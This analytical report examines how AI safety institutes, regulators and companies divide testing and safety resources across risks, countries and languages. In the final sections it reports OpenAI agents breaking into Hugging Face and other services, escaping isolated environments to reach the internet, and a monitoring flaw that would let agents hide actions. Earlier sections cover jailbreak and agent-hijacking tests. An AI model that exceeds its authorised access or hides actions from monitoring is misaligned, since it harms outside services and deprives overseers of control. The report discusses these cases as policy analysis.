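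CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part. These are better conditions than most outside testers get. But a developer that dislikes an institute's methods could stop cooperating, which gives it some influence over what the institute examines.

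### From safety to security

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said its work concerned serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and closer links with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

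Kyle also said the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department addressed through other programmes. He presented this as what the institute had always done, which is only partly convincing because the government's 2023 introduction to the institute had listed effects on society among the subjects of its tests. He kept one concern from the institute's early years, that models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them.

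The American institute changed its purpose more. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* listed six tasks for CAISI. These included focusing its evaluations on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, look for foreign influence and hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, and oppose "burdensome" regulation by other countries.

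The six tasks don't mention bias, discrimination, effects on society or loss of control over AI, though "demonstrable risks" could cover the last. The word "demonstrable" creates the same problem as OpenAI's rule of tracking only measurable dangers, because an institute that waits for a demonstration may start its research too late.

In late September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By October, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in almost the same words, with "SI" in place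 of "AI".

### What CAISI has published

CAISI appears to have published five evaluations devoted to particular developers' models between January 2025 and November 2026. All five are about Chinese models, from DeepSeek (twice), Moonshot AI (twice) and Z.ai, and include American models only for comparison. CAISI did the last one, on Moonshot's Kimi K3, with UK AISI.

The table counts the subjects of these evaluations by the main findings that NIST highlights. One evaluation can cover several subjects.

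| Subject | Evaluations, out of five |
| --- | --- |
| Hacking ability | 5 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks or to hijacking of AI agents | 2 |
| Safeguards against helping with cyberattacks | 2 |
| Chinese censorship or government narratives | 2 |
| Safeguards on biological questions | 1 |
| Chemical weapons | 0 |
| Discrimination, fraud or child sexual abuse | 0 |

CAISI's published work therefore covers one of its three named priorities well, another slightly, and the third, chemical weapons, not at all. CAISI may still test for chemical weapons risks and have good reason to keep the results secret, since a detailed report of a model's answers about nerve agents could help somebody make them. Hacking is easier to write about because testers can use artificial networks and flaws that are already public.

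UK AISI's results are harder to count because many appear in other organisations' documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered. Including Kimi K3, there are published UK AISI findings on three American models or model families and one Chinese model. This shows that UK AISI has kept Kyle's promise to test models wherever they come from. But it has tested more than 30 models, so this small sample can't show how it divides its time between countries.

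Some of the institutes' other work helps every tester. By June 2026, NIST had published guidance on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release. UK AISI develops Inspect, a free software platform for evaluations, which CAISI used to test DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

### How CAISI tested Chinese models

The first evaluation, in September 2025, followed an order in Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

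In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. These findings are useful to any company choosing a model, regardless of its view of China.

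Lutnick concluded more broadly that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evidence supports a warning about DeepSeek's models, but it couldn't show that foreign AI is dangerous in general, because CAISI tested no other foreign developer's models.

CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American models in hacking and software tasks. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in the test when asked questions in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

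For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in spring 2026, CAISI used a method from the study of school exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI converts the abilities into a score on which an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

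NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained its model on their answers. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. These precautions make its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's.

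Some of CAISI's published results don't flatter American companies. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American alternative on five of seven benchmarks. In July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model probably the most capable one with downloadable weights when it came out. GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking ability. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. CAISI would probably have left out some of these findings if it had wanted only to praise American AI.

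The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 concentrated on hacking. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so an attack on a well-protected company would be harder. In another test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 tasks, whereas the best American models did so in 20 on average.

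The timing of this study is consistent with the institutes choosing what to examine by risk. They published it four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, which nobody can take back once they are out.

### Whether American models got the same treatment

CAISI tests American models too, in some ways more thoroughly because developers supply unreleased versions and switch off safeguards, but it seems to publish less about them. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI doesn't seem to have published a comparable evaluation of an American model since then, despite completing more than 40 tests under its agreements with developers.

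Risk explains some of this difference. Anyone can download the weights of most of the Chinese models and remove their safeguards, so users need independent information. CAISI can also test a downloadable model without the developer's permission or its trade secrets, but it has to respect confidentiality when it tests a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

OpenAI's gpt-oss allows a fairer comparison, since its weights are also downloadable. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 51% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and 40% in another, while gpt-oss solved 42% and 50%, so neither was clearly more dangerous. In the first month after each model's release, people downloaded gpt-oss more than 20 times as often as Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking separately and used gpt-oss only for comparison. Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese origin explains this choice better than its expected harm does.

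American system cards include findings from UK AISI, which also weakens the argument from confidentiality. A public institute can test an unreleased American model and still have results published with the developer's consent, and CAISI could arrange the same. Transformer found none of CAISI's findings in those system cards, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

CAISI's censorship test measured whether models repeat the Chinese government's claims, using American models as the baseline. It therefore can't detect an American model that favours the US government's account of events. CAISI's mandate calls for this one-sided test, since it refers to foreign influence from adversaries' models.

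American models seem to be tested too, but largely without public scrutiny. The AI Action Plan asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models publicly but to collaborate with American developers. Treating the two groups differently serves national competition, even if the individual tests are sound.

### Who sets the agenda

The White House has taken increasing control of CAISI. In April 2026, it removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run CAISI on an acting basis.

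In May, the Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out an executive order on testing.

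CAISI published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations in July, after that instruction. Hackers could learn from either one that a freely available model would assist them, so publishing them would have been odd if officials mainly feared that assessments would help attackers. Their publication fits better with a policy of discussing Chinese models openly and American ones in private, but two cases are too few to establish this. By November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

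Under Trump's executive order of June 2, companies may submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished its framework for these tests in August but didn't publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Without the framework, outsiders can't see which models qualify or what happens if one fails.

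CAISI's results may also have little effect on major decisions. In June, the government made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days earlier. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluation had little influence.

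In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Supporters think this could bring the institute more attention and money. Critics fear that political staff will change or suppress its findings. Both could happen, because an institute close to the president is more likely to be heard but less free to publish unwelcome results.

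UK AISI also moved closer to the head of government in July, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT and put the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. One member of the Lords warned that such a reorganisation takes about a year, or three generations of frontier models. UK AISI can still share results with the companies it tests. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a minister as saying that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

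### How the EU chooses its targets

The European Commission can examine models without a voluntary agreement from the developer. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

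The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold because of its abilities or its reach. The Act presumes a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

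The reach criterion addresses a gap in the companies' own frameworks, under which a cheap model with a hundred million users may get little testing. But the compute threshold applies automatically, while the Commission has to decide to designate a smaller model. A busy office will probably start with the models already on its list. As training methods improve, more of the dangerous models may also fall below the threshold.

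Large, popular models are usually the most profitable, so commercially valuable models tend to attract scrutiny under these rules. The developer's nationality makes no legal difference. The Act's idea of systemic risk is broader than CAISI's mandate because it includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

Two other rules influence which companies the Commission is likely to pursue first. Developers have until August 2027 to make models comply if they were on the EU market before August 2025, so the new powers matter most for newer models. The Commission has also told companies that didn't sign its code of practice to expect more requests for information. It doesn't have to announce these requests, and a case could continue for months before the public hears of it, so the number of fines is a poor measure of what the Commission has done with its powers so far.

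### Dangers without a security sponsor

The best defence of the institutes' narrow focus is that governments have classified knowledge about weapons. A company can ask its model how to make a nerve agent, but it may need a government chemist to tell whether the answer would work. Intelligence agencies also know which attacks hostile states are preparing. A university doesn't need this knowledge to study discrimination in hiring.

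Few people can do this testing, so it makes sense for an institute to put many of them on the most severe dangers, such as engineered pandemics. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the US government can't yet respond to extreme dangers from frontier AI, and proposes a larger CAISI with secure computing facilities and specialised staff.

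Critics can point to harms that happened while the institutes were focused on other problems. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that UK AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A minister had just cited new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Dodds's example is partly unfair to the institute, which can't block a release even if it finds a problem. It is better evidence that voluntary tests need to be backed by a regulator.

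The more serious objection is that the institutes concentrate on dangers that most company frameworks already cover. A public tester who studies a neglected danger, such as manipulation or discrimination, might discover more new problems than one who repeats a company's hacking tests. But companies have a stake in the results of their own tests, so a second test of a catastrophic danger can be more useful than a first test of a small one. Without estimates of how much harm each test prevents, neither side can show that its allocation is better.

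Support from a powerful department seems to affect which dangers an institute examines. UK AISI got a team for fraud and child sexual abuse, which are everyday crimes rather than threats to the state, because the Home Office was a partner. Discrimination had no such partner in the security services and went to other programmes. The British budget of autumn 2026 shows a similar difference. In *Budget Bytes*, the technology industry group techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security and £23 million for an institute that studies AI's effects on the economy. Building cyber defences costs more than research on jobs, so the amounts alone don't prove that the government chose badly.

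An institute could reduce this dependence on sponsors by letting a few staff examine dangers that no department had asked about and publish what they found. If UK AISI assigned five of its hundred technical staff to this work, the other 95 could still work on security. The findings would also help ministers judge whether those dangers deserve more attention.

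## Languages, markets and everyday harms that receive less

When no government department sponsors work on a danger, protection against it depends mostly on companies' own priorities. Many of these dangers arise in deployments that have many users but little strategic value, such as a free chatbot in a poor country. In the earlier example of two equally dangerous deployments, the developer neglected the one whose failures would hurt it least. Leaked Facebook documents show how the company divided its protection between countries.

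### How Facebook divided its moderation work

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and news organisations reported their contents. Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading posts. They spent 2.8 million of those hours, or about 87%, on content from the United States. According to Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent wars, 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada. Facebook therefore spent at least 60 times as many hours per user on content from the United States as on content from elsewhere.

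Accounts differ on what the 87% covers. The NZ Herald describes it as the American share of the budget for developing algorithms that detect misinformation, and Haugen as the share devoted to English speakers. The difference matters because an algorithm trained on American posts can also help users in Britain or Nigeria, while an hour spent on one American post mostly helps Americans.

Facebook replied that the figure left out the outside fact-checkers it had hired in India, according to FairPlanet's *facebook allows hate speech and misinformation in india*, which puts the American share at 80%. These fact-checkers could hardly have made up the difference, because matching the American hours per user elsewhere would have required outside organisations to contribute almost 25 million hours a year, nearly eight times Facebook's own total. One fact-checker told the BBC that his organisation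 had no authority over what Facebook did with a post it had flagged.

However, a company that allocates safety work by risk wouldn't necessarily spend equal hours per user. Facebook may have expected misinformation to do more harm in the United States, which held a presidential election in 2020. Facebook's own rankings of countries help to check whether it did.

Platformer's *The tier list* describes how Facebook sorted countries at the end of 2019 to decide how much protection their elections would get. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero, where "war rooms" monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one and got slightly less protection. Another 22 countries were in tier two and had no war rooms. In all other countries, Facebook would review election posts only if moderators passed them on.

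Facebook also reviewed every six months which countries had the highest risk of violence. *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021) lists the factors the company considered, including social tensions, how central its apps had become to a society, and current events such as elections or atrocities. Revenue is not on the list, so Facebook's stated policy was to allocate by risk.

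A high ranking did not always bring the necessary tools. Platformer found that Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although it had put all three in its highest risk group. It also had no hate speech classifiers for Ethiopia, which was in a civil war. India was in tier zero, but Facebook's investigators there wrote that much harmful content went undetected because they lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali.

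Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company followed United Nations principles under which businesses should consider the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. Part of the gap is due to development time, since an internal note estimated that a hate speech classifier takes about a year to build. By October 2021, Facebook said it was detecting hate speech proactively in Amharic, Oromo, Burmese, Hindi and Bengali. But in 2019 a manager had written that the moderation budget was running out and would force cuts in capacity. Facebook seems to have ranked countries by risk and then covered as many as its budget allowed.

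India ranked as a high priority, but political considerations still affected how Facebook protected users there. Facebook's investigators found that one user in the RSS, a nationalist organisation with ties to the Indian government, had generated more than 30 million views. They had not proposed the group for designation, a possible step towards penalties, because of "political sensitivities". This looks like an exemption if Facebook wanted to protect its business in India, but less so if it feared for the safety of its staff there.

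### Safety in languages other than English

Safety training protects a model's users better in some languages than in others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which GPT-4's safeguards failed for 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) and for under 1% in English.

The gap now seems much smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, on the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 (9.3%) across the other five languages. If language made no difference, the chance that all 35 would fall outside English would be below 0.2%.

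However, one program translated the requests and another judged the answers, and both may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. The 24% rate for one group of Yoruba requests is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also found the fewest harmful answers in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any individual model.

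*IndicSafe* (2026) covers 12 South Asian languages with over 1.2 billion speakers and reports that the safety verdicts on a request agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, modest inconsistency in each language could produce a figure this low. A model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, would give that verdict in all 12 about 12% of the time.

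*IndicSafe* also found that some models refused harmless requests in low-resource languages, while others missed harmful content. People who write in these languages can therefore get both a worse product and worse protection.

Translated tests may miss some problems. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested leading open models with requests adapted to local cultures and found failures that translated requests did not reveal. A developer that only translates its English tests won't check for a scam or an insult specific to one country.

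### Missing data or missing money

Poor protection in a language can result from a lack of training data or from a decision not to spend money on that language, and most language tests don't show which. A model trained on little Yoruba text may misunderstand a request or write nonsense. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, notes that models also follow instructions less reliably in such languages.

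Some test designs can separate weak safety from weak writing. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) has models choose between fixed answers and compares the probabilities they assign to each, so a model's bad grammar doesn't affect the result. *A Translational Note* dropped the requests about copyright from its comparison because they turned out to measure ability instead of safety. Neither method shows why the safety training was weak.

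*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' internal patterns for harmful requests in low-resource languages connect only weakly to those for harmful requests in English. This suggests that developers can't fix weak safety in these languages just by doing more safety training in English. But the evidence is correlational, and it can't show whether a developer had no suitable data or had never paid for any.

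The best way to separate the causes of the safety gap between languages is to add safety training in a neglected language to an existing model and measure the gap again. If the gap shrinks while the model's general knowledge of the language stays the same, a shortage of ordinary text can't have been the whole cause. *How I Aligned Your Model* takes this approach and also checks whether the model starts refusing harmless requests.

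The two causes also overlap, because a company can pay native speakers to write the missing examples. Facebook's classifiers for Amharic and Oromo show that a company can build safeguards for neglected languages once it makes them a priority. AI developers can also use machine translation, which costs less. *Harm Is Behavioural* reports that one recent guard model, which screens text for harm, is claimed to cover 119 languages, and that such models depend substantially on translated English safety data. The number of languages listed on a product page is therefore weak evidence that speakers of those languages are equally protected.

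None of this shows that strategic value causes the gap. Developers may spend less on a low-resource language because the same protection costs more there, which would lower the best amount to spend for society as well as for the company. A better test would compare two languages that have similar amounts of text but differ in how rich their speakers are.

### What company researchers study

Published research gives a broader view of what companies neglect. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided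 credit for it among those institutions.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a product reaches its users. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses. The table shows some of their counts, with rates calculated from totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
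| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |

Companies wrote about factual and coding errors at twice the rate of universities, as one would expect if they favour problems that annoy paying customers. They wrote about medicine and misinformation at a much lower rate than universities did. But the two groups hardly differ on persuasion, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought that concentrates on unlikely but catastrophic dangers. They say it spread from companies to universities.

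The keyword search was narrow. For medicine, it looked for "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that only mentions doctors and patients. The counts also include papers that aren't about safety. Across both groups, only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were safety papers. The amount of published safety research on these subjects could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

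An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found 80 papers on developing AI safely from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It covered only that topic, so it can't show whether attention to harms from AI in use rose or fell.

A count of papers also leaves out unpublished work. A product team that adjusts how a chatbot answers medical questions may prevent a lot of harm without writing a paper. Companies have a legal reason to keep such work private, because a study showing that their product misleads patients could help someone sue them. Published papers therefore probably understate companies' work on everyday harms more than their work on future dangers. Papers alone can't show how large this difference is. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to records of how people use the products.

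### Children and teenagers on chatbots

The protection of minors was neglected but has since gained resources. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards against the relationship he developed with a chatbot and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other families sued too, and in 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI over his death.

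In autumn 2025, Character.AI said it would no longer let users under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT and that California passed laws in 2025 to make chatbots safer. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google, which now employs them, agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not immediately disclose the terms.

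Strauss and colleagues searched for papers up to March 2025, five months after Garcia sued, and found none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The order of events suggests that the lawsuits drew attention to the problem. But a death is also evidence about risk, so a company that allocated by risk should have responded too. It would have had less reason to wait as long as Character.AI did. Garcia's son died seven months before she sued, and the company introduced its restriction about a year after the lawsuit.

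Outsiders know little about how well the measures work. Neither company appears to have published how many minors get past its age checks, or how often its chatbots respond badly to a teenager in distress. Even a low failure rate would affect many people, because nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots daily, according to a December 2025 Pew Research Center study that Duffy cites. OpenAI could have independent testers hold the same simulated conversations with and without parental controls and publish how the results differ.

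*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints against the company from October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, collecting children's data without proper consent and releasing models after too little testing. Plaintiffs also say that some guardrails are easy to get around. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that one of the private cases, which it filed, concerns the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and the plaintiffs have an interest in describing the safeguards as weak.

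Lawsuits also have less effect on a company close to bankruptcy. It may be unable to afford better safeguards, and the threat of further damages gives it little reason to find the money. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after the lawsuits and serious revenue problems, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

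### Whether severe harms should come first

AI companies can defend their priorities by arguing that they put the most severe harms first, as in their rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Allocating safety resources by risk may require this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe danger has an expected harm of 1,000 and an everyday one of 50, and that each unit of safety work removes about 26% of whatever harm remains. The first ten units should all go to the severe danger, which reduces its remaining harm to about 50. Further units should be divided equally between the two. A small company with fewer than ten units would be right to ignore the everyday danger, but a company with hundreds of safety staff may have far more than ten.

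The severity of a harm is a poor explanation for why safeguards differ between languages, because instructions for a biological weapon are as dangerous in Swahili as in English. A company that put severe harms first would make its safeguards against such requests work in every language its model can use, even if it left gaps for lesser harms such as bad tax advice. A gap in one language can also endanger people who don't speak it. The company could reply that its model's answers are less useful, and so less dangerous, in languages it handles poorly. Tests that compare safeguards and the usefulness of answers across languages, separately for each type of harm, would show whether that is true.

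Severity of harm also doesn't easily explain how Facebook divided its hours. Its own reviews put Ethiopia and Myanmar among the countries most at risk of violence, yet most of the hours went to the United States. Past spending had created much of Facebook's advantage at home, where it already had staff and classifiers. The company could argue that this advantage let it reduce harm more effectively there, but a company that always invests where its tools already work best will keep neglecting the same countries.

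The severity of biological and cyber risks is also a weak reason for the delay in protecting minors. Parental controls are ordinary software, and a large developer could probably have built them before the lawsuits without moving many people off work on those risks.

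## What makes companies change their safety priorities

Character.AI restricted conversations with minors about a year after a bereaved mother sued it. OpenAI and Anthropic responded much faster in 2026, when the danger came from their most advanced models. Both companies delayed training, shifted resources to safety work and held back models they could have sold. Each change has at least a rough date, so outsiders can compare what happened just before it with what the company gave up and how soon it returned to normal.

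### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each piece of work separately before letting it resume.

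The two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on OpenAI's largest planned run got more attention. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, after tightening its security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. If the hold on the largest run began after OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, it lasted less than six weeks.

OpenAI didn't quantify the setback to its research. When it restarted work, it moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, while many other Astra workloads had to wait. A company that only wanted to get back to building products would probably have chosen the opposite order. Still, OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers only six days after restarting the large run.

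The new safeguards soon failed. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, showing that the August repairs had left serious gaps.

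OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the more lasting change, training and evaluating frontier models in offline environments with several layers of isolation. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

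OpenAI kept launching products during the second pause. Four days after announcing it, the company released a new model that it rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). OpenAI says it treats research differently because unfinished models may not have completed their safety training. That reason is based on risk, but the arrangement also protects current revenue.

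Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger commercial sacrifice. OpenAI had planned to release this update of its flagship in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a valuable release because of a test result, before the model had harmed any customers. But the company was already in its second pause, and the recent escape may have made it take a bad result more seriously. Business customers would also have disliked a model that exceeded its permissions. In a review of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2, so OpenAI may have lost only one update.

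### Anthropic's staff and its next model

Anthropic's transfer of roughly 150 product engineers is harder to link to one event. The company described it in August, but it began in early April, before the summer's breaches and in the same month that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The most likely trigger is therefore what Anthropic had learned about its own models' hacking skills. The transfer delayed new product features but was mostly temporary.

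Anthropic's later transfers came from the teams that build its models. By November 30, it had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people are about 2% of the roughly 5,300 Anthropic employed at the end of September, but people who train models are harder to replace than average employees, and moving them directly slows the next model.

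Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model (the initial stage, when it learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Scripps News adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the release pause will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

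Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an estimate of what a delay would cost. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that over 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If all of Anthropic's growth depended on new models and its whole schedule slipped by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, assuming the third quarter's growth rate. That is about $2.6 billion in a quarter of that size. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time, and larger if customers left permanently for a rival.

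In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The public could observe only the last nine weeks of that delay, after the April announcement.

### The same delay in October and November

On October 26, five weeks before Amodei's November essay, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company listed the delay among the risk factors in its share prospectus. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

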